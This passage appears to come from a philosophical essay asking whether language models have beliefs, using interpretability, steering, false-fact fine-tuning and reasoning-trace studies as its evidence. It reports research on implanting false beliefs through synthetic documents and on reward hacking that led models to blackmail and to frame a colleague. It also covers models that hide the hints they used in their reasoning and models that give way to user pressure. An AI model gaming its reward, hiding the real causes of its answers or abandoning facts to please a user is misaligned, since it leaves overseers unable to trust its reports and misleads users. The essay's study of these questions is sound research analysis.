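Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude correctly answered "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to the B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had reached 1945. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and in the graph for a scrambled request to write malware, almost everything above the words of the request was error nodes. The graphs also omit features that matter because something has suppressed them. The transcoder may also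 reach the right outputs by different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by altering features in the original model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes.

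In one example, Claude completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

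When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

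Later work gives a reason to doubt part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths than single-layer transcoders, but they acknowledged that the shorter paths might misrepresent the original model. A LessWrong forum post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, shows how this can happen. In a toy model with known workings, the penalty on active features encouraged the transcoder to replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

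The direct connection from Dallas to Austin might therefore be partly an artefact. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the step appeared in the graph despite this bias and the swap changed the original model's answer. Researchers from five organisations have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that also processes images. That study uses single-layer transcoders, which can't skip steps in the same way.

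The swap shows that the network uses the Texas features, but it is less clear what belief, if any, they amount to. They represent a state, whereas a belief would be something like "Dallas is in Texas." If the swap had made the model believe that Dallas is in California, the model should also conclude that Dallas's state has a Pacific coast and that someone can drive from Dallas to Oakland without leaving the state. Lindsey and colleagues checked only the capital. The features might just hold the name of whichever state the sentence is about, like the value slot that held the colour of the cup.

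Another of their examples looks more like a belief. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver results, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. The pregnancy and the blood pressure did most to activate these features, which promoted both visual disturbances and protein in the urine. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis it had represented, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

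Here several pieces of evidence produce one state, which supports more than one conclusion. In the original run, Claude also later named preeclampsia as its reason for the question. These results show a small degree of what Stich called inferential integration and access. But this was a single textbook case, and in another medical example the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was really weighing one diagnosis against the other.

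### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. In one, features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The broader pattern was more consistent, since interfering with the last digits left the estimate of size mostly intact, and vice versa.

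When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same parallel routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through weight adjustments that improved its predictions. Because these are separate processes, the model's explanation may not match how it adds.

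The model's inability to report its features for addition doesn't show that they are subdoxastic, because Stich's test of access is about the content of a state, not how someone uses it. A woman who recalls her mother's maiden name can't say how she retrieved it, but she still believes that it was her mother's name. If asked whether a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, Claude would presumably answer yes. That wouldn't settle whether the features are subdoxastic, because the answer might come from somewhere else in the network. Similarly, a linguist can believe a rule of grammar because she read it in a textbook, while her language system stores the same rule separately. Researchers would have to suppress the features and ask Claude again to test whether its answer depends on them.

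The feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to conclusions about publishing and astronomy as well as arithmetic, in each case by adding, much as the visual system's record of displacement helps people see the depth of many different objects.

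### One variable for examples and steering

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that these examples and activation steering both change the same quantity, the model's degree of belief in a concept.

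They used five sets of 1,000 statements, each set designed to pick out a trait or outlook, such as narcissism or the view that life has no meaning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each statement was something it would say. Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as, for example, a narcissist would. They also steered the model towards or away from the same persona, using a difference between average activations.

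Let c be the persona, c′ everything that doesn't fit it, and x the examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds of c after the examples are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better c predicts the examples than c′ does:

o(c|x) = [p(c)/p(c′)] × [p(x|c)/p(x|c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering adds a constant amount to this sum for each unit of strength, and that each new example adds less than the one before. This gives

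log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N the number of examples and b the log odds with neither. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and α sets how quickly the examples lose their force. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(−log o(c|x))).

Suppose that a is 2, b is −4, and γ and α are both 0.5. Without steering, 16 examples give log odds of −4 + 0.5 × 4 = −2, or a probability of 12 per cent. It takes 64 examples to reach 50 per cent, and 100 to reach 73. With steering of strength 1, the model gets to 50 per cent after only 16. In general, the crossover comes at

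N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

The researchers estimated the four constants from the model's behaviour at some steering strengths and used them to predict its behaviour at others. Averaged over the five sets, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. That is an impressive fit for such a simple equation, though the constants describe averages over many prompts, not individual answers. The equation also fails under very strong steering. Steering had no clear effect in most layers, and it hardly affected some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

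The fit doesn't show that the quantity is a belief. When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the log odds are the difference between the two scores, so any model's answers have log odds. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples and steering add up on this scale, in amounts they can predict, but influences can add up without being evidence. A Bayesian believer should become less confident when the evidence turns against her, and in these experiments every example fitted the persona. Mixing in examples that didn't fit would have been a better test of whether the model weighs evidence.

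If the quantity is a belief, it is also an odd one to attribute to the Assistant. Evidence that the speaker in a text is a narcissist is evidence about who is speaking, and believing that someone is a narcissist is different from being one. In Marks and colleagues' terms, the belief would belong to the author, who is working out which character to write.

### Paris against New York

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines beliefs as representations that emerge in response to an input and influence later computation, whether or not they are true. Suppose a user claims, citing the BBC, that New York is the capital of France, and then asks the model what the capital is. The paper treats the model's internal representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs.

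To measure which one dominates, they let the model reason in writing before its final answer and record its activations throughout. They insert each recorded state into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentions Paris, the state scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. They repeat this at several layers of the second run and count a mention in any of them. The dominance of a belief b during a stretch of reasoning g is its average score over all positions i and layers ℓ:

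BD(g, b) = (1/(|g|·L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b).

Here |g| is the number of positions, L the number of layers, and ψ the score for the state h. If Paris appears for 60 of 100 states and New York for 20, the difference in dominance is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. In practice, the researchers used only middle-to-late layers, and only positions where at least one of the two answers appeared.

The test used factual questions that Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B normally answered correctly. The table gives the median difference for 300 questions, with positive numbers favouring the true answer.

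| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned neutrally ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
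| The false answer, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

A neutral mention of New York had much less effect than a claim that it was the capital, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word. Within each kind of prompt, the difference also tended to favour the answer the model then gave.

To test whether dominance affects the answer, the researchers took a state that encoded the losing option and added it to the activations at regular intervals during the reasoning. They counted this as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction. This happened for 67 to 85 per cent of the factual questions, depending on the model and the direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Success rates were similar for a task in which the model had to decide what a pronoun referred to. The results show an influence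 on the answer, but not how often the answer changed. For example, a cut in the lead of "Paris" from four points to three would count as a success, even though the model would still most likely say "Paris".

The measure may also partly reflect what the model has already written. If a trace contains a long discussion of New York, "New York" can be decoded from many of its states. Averaging over the whole trace reduces the effect of a passing mention but not of a long discussion. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text for future work.

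The researchers also tested whether the models had any access to these states. A model saw 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the answers had been, and had to label new questions without being told what the numbers meant. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. When the researchers inserted a state encoding the false answer, Gemma gave that answer the highest label 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. These results show some sensitivity to an internal state. Other researchers have tested for this by injecting concepts and asking models what they notice. But Stich's test would require the model to affirm that New York is the capital, rather than guess a number that tracks how strongly it represents New York.

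### Whether the model contradicts itself

Taken literally, the definition that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use implies that the model believes both that the capital of France is Paris and that it is New York. Their method can't establish this, because it detects a representation of a city, which the model would need whether it was affirming or denying that New York is the capital. Similarly, a judge comparing two incompatible stories has to keep both in mind but need not believe either.

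Another possibility is that the two representations are subpersonal candidates, and the model as a whole believes only the one that wins. Similarly, the human visual system might have to settle between two interpretations of an ambiguous drawing before the viewer sees anything definite. An interpretationist would find this view natural, since she would judge what the model believes by its answer and later actions. But competition doesn't by itself make states subpersonal. A person wondering whether today is Tuesday or Wednesday also goes back and forth between two options, and her wondering is at the personal level. In these experiments, the competition lasts through a written trace in which the model may set out the case for each answer, so it isn't obviously hidden from the model in the way that displacement is hidden from a viewer.

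The results for instructions suggest that the measure tracks something other than belief. Whether a claim comes from an encyclopaedia or from Reddit is evidence about whether it is true, whereas an instruction to defer to the user is mostly about what to do and provides almost no evidence about France. Yet in both models, the choice of instruction changed the difference in dominance more than the choice of source did. In Gemma, the difference fell from −0.01 to −0.49 when the instruction changed, but only from −0.22 to −0.40 when the source changed. We would expect the engineer's working assumption about the bridge to show the same pattern. Dominance may measure which answer the model accepts for the task, in Bratman's sense, and a model could accept New York while believing Paris without contradicting itself.

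To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need to know what else each representation affects. They could ask the model, in the same conversation, where the French president works and which city a diplomat should fly to. If the state for New York changed only the answer to the original question, it would be as isolated as Stich's examples. If it also changed related answers, while the state for Paris continued to guide other answers, the case for contradictory beliefs would be stronger.

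### Causes that are not beliefs

If a neuroscientist could alter the record of displacement in someone looking at one of Julesz's images, the depth that person saw would change in a way as specific and predictable as the change from Austin to Sacramento. Such an effect can't show that the altered state is a belief, because subdoxastic states also have effects. The same applies when researchers steer a model along a truth direction and it becomes more likely to agree with a sentence.

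Researchers can still learn more from interventions than from probes if they look at more than one effect. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The researchers replaced features for "small" with features for "hot" that they had found using an English prompt, and in each language the model gave a word for the opposite of "hot". The model therefore uses the same representation in all three languages, but for the same task in each, whereas a belief should also contribute to different kinds of inference.

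A failure to find such effects would be hard to interpret. The researcher may have altered the wrong place. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the rhyme that Claude had planned for a couplet, the change worked only at the line break before the second line. The rest of the network may also counteract the change. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features for one sentence doesn't alter the weights or whatever they encode about Dallas. If the altered model named Sacramento as the capital but still said that Dallas was near Oklahoma, the California features might be isolated from the model's other internal states, or its standing knowledge of Texas might be correcting an occurrent mistake.

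## Experiments that train false facts into a model

Researchers can change a model's weights, instead of altering its activations, by training it on documents that present a falsehood as true. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

The method is useful for testing inferential integration, Stich's requirement that a belief combine with almost any other. If a model comes to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, its beliefs about ovens, recipes and burns should change too. If training has only produced something like his subdoxastic states, the change should be confined to a few kinds of answer. A false fact makes a better test than a true one because the model might have memorised many of a true fact's consequences from ordinary text.

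### Documents from a false world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, as in the first stage of a model's training.

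They compared this with two other methods. In one, they put the falsehood in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions Claude wrote. In the other, they used a program called AlphaEdit to rewrite the weights that connect a subject, such as the right temperature for cakes, to a particular answer.

The facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after Llama's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, which Slocum and colleagues call egregious, included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

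### Use in related tasks

The researchers tested how far each fact spread by giving the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked for rough estimates of quantities the fact would affect, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one.

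Both the documents and the system prompts led Llama to use most of the false facts in these tasks, while AlphaEdit generally did not. After training on the false law of gravity, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the model gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The visual system's record of displacement has a much narrower range of effects.

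However, the description of each false world included some of the fact's consequences, and among 40,000 documents about hot ovens, a few probably discussed safety in bakeries. The model may therefore have learned some of the answers during training instead of working them out. Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, keeping the total at 40,000. When all the documents were paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with varied documents, but it applied the fact much less in other contexts. They conclude that variety makes a model integrate a fact with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents would also contain more of the answers. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing every document that mentions a particular consequence and then testing the model on that consequence.

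Information can also spread without inference. When the researchers left out both the web pages and the marker they normally put at the start of each document, models sometimes brought up the false fact where it didn't belong. For example, a reply about careers in healthcare policy mentioned a drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system. A person could likewise mention a drug in every conversation without drawing conclusions from what she believes about it.

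### Combining two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on facts about fictional people, so that the models could not have already seen the answers in their training text. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They were then asked two-hop questions, which require both facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training included the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw the two facts only separately.

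The models could recall the separate facts. They usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly if they first wrote out whom Russ had married, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The model may fail because the weights connecting Hay to Showing are in an earlier layer than the one where it retrieves "Hay", so the name can reach them only if the model writes it down. But Balesni and colleagues point out that if the facts were spread evenly across the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50 per cent. They also trained the marriages into the first half of Llama 3 8B's layers and the birthplaces mostly into later ones, and the model still failed.

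They suspect that the model represents "Hay" one way when producing it as an answer and another way when using it to look something up. An experiment by Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, fits this idea. They built small transformers that run through their layers twice and, in between, turn the intermediate name back into the kind of vector that a written token has. Two of the three versions, when trained to predict only the answers, answered almost all of the new two-hop questions, while a standard transformer answered almost none. When Zhang and Chen trained the models on every token, as developers do with language models, accuracy rose and then fell.

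Balesni and colleagues found that models could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, though the model might have learned to connect Russ directly with Showing. Models also sometimes succeeded when they had to combine a new fact with one they already knew. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly, although it knew the second fact about 65 per cent of the time.

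Newer models do better with facts they already know. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published tests with questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) *ImplicitHop* (2026) compared remembered facts with facts stated in the prompt. The people and places in the prompt had invented names so that models couldn't rely on memory. The table shows accuracy when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

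| Source of the two facts | Models | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training documents | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Chance | Balesni and colleagues |
| One from new training, one already known | Llama 3 8B | About 20% | Balesni and colleagues |
| Both already known | Claude Opus 4 | 31% | Redwood Research |
| Both already known | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | Redwood Research |
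| Both already known | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models | 37–64% | *ImplicitHop* |
| Both in the prompt | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models | At least 94% | *ImplicitHop* |

When three facts had to be combined, Gemini's accuracy fell to 34 per cent and Opus's to 7 per cent. Models don't reliably combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the best eight-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on a trillion tokens correctly answered about half of the simplest two-hop questions about birth years, compared with a third expected from guessing.

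These results don't show that the facts in a model's weights are subdoxastic. A woman might know whom Russ married and where Hay was born, but not connect the two until she stops to think. Someone looking at a Julesz image can't draw conclusions from the displacement however long they think, whereas models easily combined separately learned facts once they could write. The results suggest that models often combine facts over many passes, with the text carrying the intermediate step. That makes it harder to say that a single pass contains the model's beliefs in Stich's sense. Slocum and colleagues' tests don't settle whether it does, because the model could usually write a long answer.

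### Resistance to argument

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model would defend the false facts. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text asserting the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. The model usually held its position if it had learned the fact from documents, but often gave it up if the fact came from a system prompt. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and changed sides in at most 10 per cent of its traces.

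The egregious facts were the main exception. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model may have held contradictory beliefs, or it may have learned a formula for physics problems that had little connection with its other information about gravity. The lower the probability the original model assigned to a falsehood, the harder the falsehood was to implant.

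Resistance to argument may not be a mark of belief. The depth a viewer sees in a Julesz image also stays the same no matter what anyone tells them. Beliefs are supposed to respond to reasons, and Claude was giving the model good ones by pointing out contradictions. People also cling to beliefs despite good arguments, so a model that resists argument may still have beliefs. But we would learn more by checking whether it yields to strong evidence but not to weak evidence.

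Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models resist pressure to abandon a claim when given no evidence against the claim itself. They tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust, and others to general scepticism, such as the argument that the model had learned everything from data it couldn't check.

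All the models eventually gave way on at least one path through the conversation. The eight from October 2025 typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to trust were enough. Some of the eight tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but yielded to the sceptical arguments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five facts did not function as core beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an objection, because so many other beliefs depend on them.

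Their criterion is strict, since a model failed if it gave way in any of five attempts, and suspending judgement counted as giving way. The researchers didn't test people with the same script or compare the five facts with less central ones, which a model might have abandoned sooner. They also acknowledge that a model might only be accommodating the user. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, for example, it described ships receding into the distance without dipping below the horizon. It may have inferred this from a new belief, or it may still have been playing along. A question about the flight from Sydney to Santiago, asked as a real request for help, would be a better test of whether its opinion had changed.

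### Internal evidence and later training

Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to the implanted facts. After the model was trained on the documents, the probes tended to classify the false statement as true and the original fact as false, except for the most blatantly false claims. The same happened when the falsehood came from a system prompt, even though the prompted model readily abandoned it under pressure. This supports Friedman and Duede's suspicion that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, since the prompted model seems to have adopted the falsehood only for the conversation.

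A stricter test used probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained each probe on all but one of these facts and 20 others that they had not implanted. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Identifying a false fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probes may, for example, have picked up on the synthetic documents' unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

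Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They count a response as showing belief if the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B did this 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

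This measure partly reflects how the model talks about its sources. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. But someone who says "I read it in the newspaper" may still believe what she read. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. They warn that this makes high scores harder to trust, because the training targets the behaviour they use as evidence of belief.

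The researchers therefore also translated activations from the middle layers into the words they would tend to produce, and looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken". Such words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but not when the trained model did. The training had apparently removed an internal sign of disbelief. This doesn't establish that the trained model believed the false facts, and it still gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

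Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned next. They studied reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by making a program quit before any tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other ways, as the models trained to write insecure code did. Telling them during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider bad behavior. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked about it directly, in related tasks and in debates.

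Next, they trained it on coding problems that rewarded hacking. Its average scores for misaligned behaviour, which included blackmail and framing a colleague, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs. Models that had not been trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had apparently increased misaligned behaviour. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

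A belief may not have to control how rewards change a model's weights, since those changes aren't a kind of inference. But if the model had really come to see hacking as harmless, it is hard to see why learning to hack should have made it more malicious. Its statements about hacking seem to have been at least partly separate from the association that shaped its later behaviour. So passing tests like those of Slocum and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a new belief has replaced the old one.

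### What Qwen3 supposedly believes

Training can also teach a model to state a falsehood only as part of a role. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each training document stating that it was synthetic and designed to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the training's effect for egregious facts but made little difference for the others. In another version, they trained the model on conversations with a system prompt stating that the facts were false and instructing it to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers, so it had apparently learned only to pretend when instructed to.

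*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a false belief and also giving the correct information. In one case, the false belief was that an enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid. The researchers then asked the model what Qwen3 believes and whether the enzyme needs lipoic acid, using different system prompts.

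The model said that Qwen3 held the false belief whatever the system prompt was. It gave the false answer about the enzyme itself more often when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen3 than when the prompt told it that it was Claude or there was no system prompt. It did so most often when the prompt asked it to role-play Qwen3. When the researchers put some of the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model still reported Qwen3's supposed belief but didn't adopt it.

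The researchers wanted to know whether the model predicts what Qwen3 would say, mistakes included, or is itself Qwen3 and answers using everything it has learned. The results for lipoic acid fit the prediction hypothesis. But the model gave the false answer much less often when the falsehood could harm a user, such as that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures. If it were only predicting Qwen3, we might expect it to reproduce dangerous mistakes as readily as harmless ones, unless it predicted that Qwen3 was unlikely to make them. Two other results did not fit either. The model largely failed to adopt a harmless falsehood about haemoglobin, and it gave the false answer that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often when addressed as Claude as when addressed as Qwen3. The researchers consider this a negative result for the prediction hypothesis.

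The persona is a better candidate than the network for holding the false belief about lipoic acid, if anything holds it. The same weights produce the correct answer more often when the prompt names Claude, so they still contain the correct information. The network may represent Qwen3's mistake as other models represent Anna's mistake about the cup, except that here it also speaks as the character who is mistaken. An interpretationist could attribute the belief to Qwen3 if the mistake guided its advice and conclusions throughout a conversation, but would be less inclined to if the model were only following an instruction to act like the Qwen3 in the documents. The researchers think the model may be doing this even when the prompt merely gives the model's name. They propose training the model to identify as a particular persona and then testing it without a system prompt.

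The model also took on Qwen3's mistake more slowly when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The false answers appeared within 500 training steps under the Qwen3 prompts without reasoning, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach the same level with it. Reasoning may have given the model's knowledge of the correct chemistry more chances to influence the answer.

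## Experiments on reasoning traces

Models that could not combine two separately learned facts when they had to answer immediately could usually do so after writing a reasoning trace. One possible interpretation is that the trace is the model's own reasoning and the forward passes are only the machinery behind it. Some philosophers make a similar distinction within human thinking.

### Slow thinking as something a person does

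Many psychologists divide human thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious, while Type 2 is slow, effortful and conscious. A woman asked to multiply 17 by 24 may sense at once that the answer is around 400, and then work out that it is 408. Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot's immediate answers to Type 1 and its reasoning traces to Type 2. It adds that chatbots that answer without a trace tend to take the same shortcuts as people on tasks designed to expose biases in human intuition.

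Frankish (2013), in *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction*, proposed that agency separates slow reasoning from fast processing. He thinks slow reasoning is like singing, because a person does it intentionally, in response to what she believes and wants. He calls fast processing subpersonal and likens it to pumping blood, which only her heart does.

*Technology & the Human Minds*, Strasser's slides on a later chapter by Frankish, presents Frankish's example of long division. Someone dividing 408 by 17 on paper deliberately writes each numeral in its place, but the simpler calculations just come to her. What she has written then prompts the next step. Inner speech works the same way, as when she asks herself where she left the remote control and an answer occurs to her. Frankish concludes that the brain has no separate system for slow thinking. People learn from one another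 how to prompt themselves, and these habits put their fast processes to new uses.

Reasoning traces resemble human slow thinking in several ways. The same network writes traces and answers directly, with no extra part for reasoning. Frankish says that slow thinking is slow because it consists of cycles of fast processing, and the same is true of traces. Each pass is quick, and the model gets further only because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. Models also learn many of their ways of reasoning from text that people wrote.

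But a model produces all its text in such cycles, including recipes and rhymes. For Frankish, the steps of a long division are the person's reasoning because she performs them intentionally, perhaps because she wants the answer and believes that writing down remainders will help. A trace is reasoning in this sense only if the model has beliefs and desires that guide what it writes, and the form of the trace can't show that it does.

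Drayson, in *Personal/subpersonal distinction*, objects to drawing the line where Frankish does. Psychologists usually treat Type 1 and Type 2 as two kinds of subpersonal explanation. Type 1 explanations describe parallel processing without symbols in older areas of the brain, and Type 2 explanations describe step-by-step processing of symbols in newer areas. Either kind can explain something we attribute to the person. For example, most English speakers say "cute old purple house" and not "purple old cute house" without being aware of any rule, yet we credit them with the ability to order adjectives. Similarly, a quick answer might belong to the model as a whole as much as a long trace does, and forward passes explain both at the subpersonal level.

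Frankish can accept some of this, since he says that slow thinking is partly made up of fast processing. His earlier book *Mind and Supermind* even describes two levels of belief above the subpersonal level. The lower level consists of unconscious beliefs, which are dispositions to behave in certain ways, and the higher level consists of conscious beliefs, which people can actively form. On this view, a quick answer could express a lower-level belief, so even someone who thinks of a trace as slow reasoning doesn't have to place everything that happens without a trace at the subpersonal level.

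There are at least three ways to understand a trace. It might be reasoning by the whole system, in which case the answer should depend on it, as the result of a long division depends on the numerals written along the way. It might be a report on reasoning done elsewhere, in which case it should describe what caused the answer, even if deleting it would not change the answer. Or it might be another output of the mechanism that produces the answer, without contributing to the answer or describing what caused it. A trace could also be both reasoning and a report. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the answer, and they have tested this by introducing causes themselves and checking whether the trace reflects them.

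### Hints that models use without mentioning

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. In one kind, the user suggested an answer. In others, the answer appeared in metadata attached to the question, in the code of a program that would grade the reply, or in a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one.

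Suppose the researchers ask the model which planet has the shortest day, with Mercury, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as the options. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Jupiter". The researchers ask again with metadata that lists "Saturn" as the answer. If the model now answers "Saturn", they infer that it used the hint, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. They then check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its trace. If it writes only about how fast Saturn spins, they count the trace as unfaithful.

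A model might also have changed its answer by chance. Let p be the proportion of questions on which it switches to the hinted answer, and q the proportion on which it switches to some other answer that the hint didn't suggest. With n options, there are n − 2 such answers, so chance should account for switches to the hinted answer on about q/(n − 2) of the questions. The proportion of switches that the hint caused is then

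α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p).

If p is 40 per cent, q is 8 per cent and there are four options, α is 0.9. Chen and colleagues divided the raw disclosure rate by α, so a model that mentioned the hint after 18 per cent of its switches would score 20 per cent.

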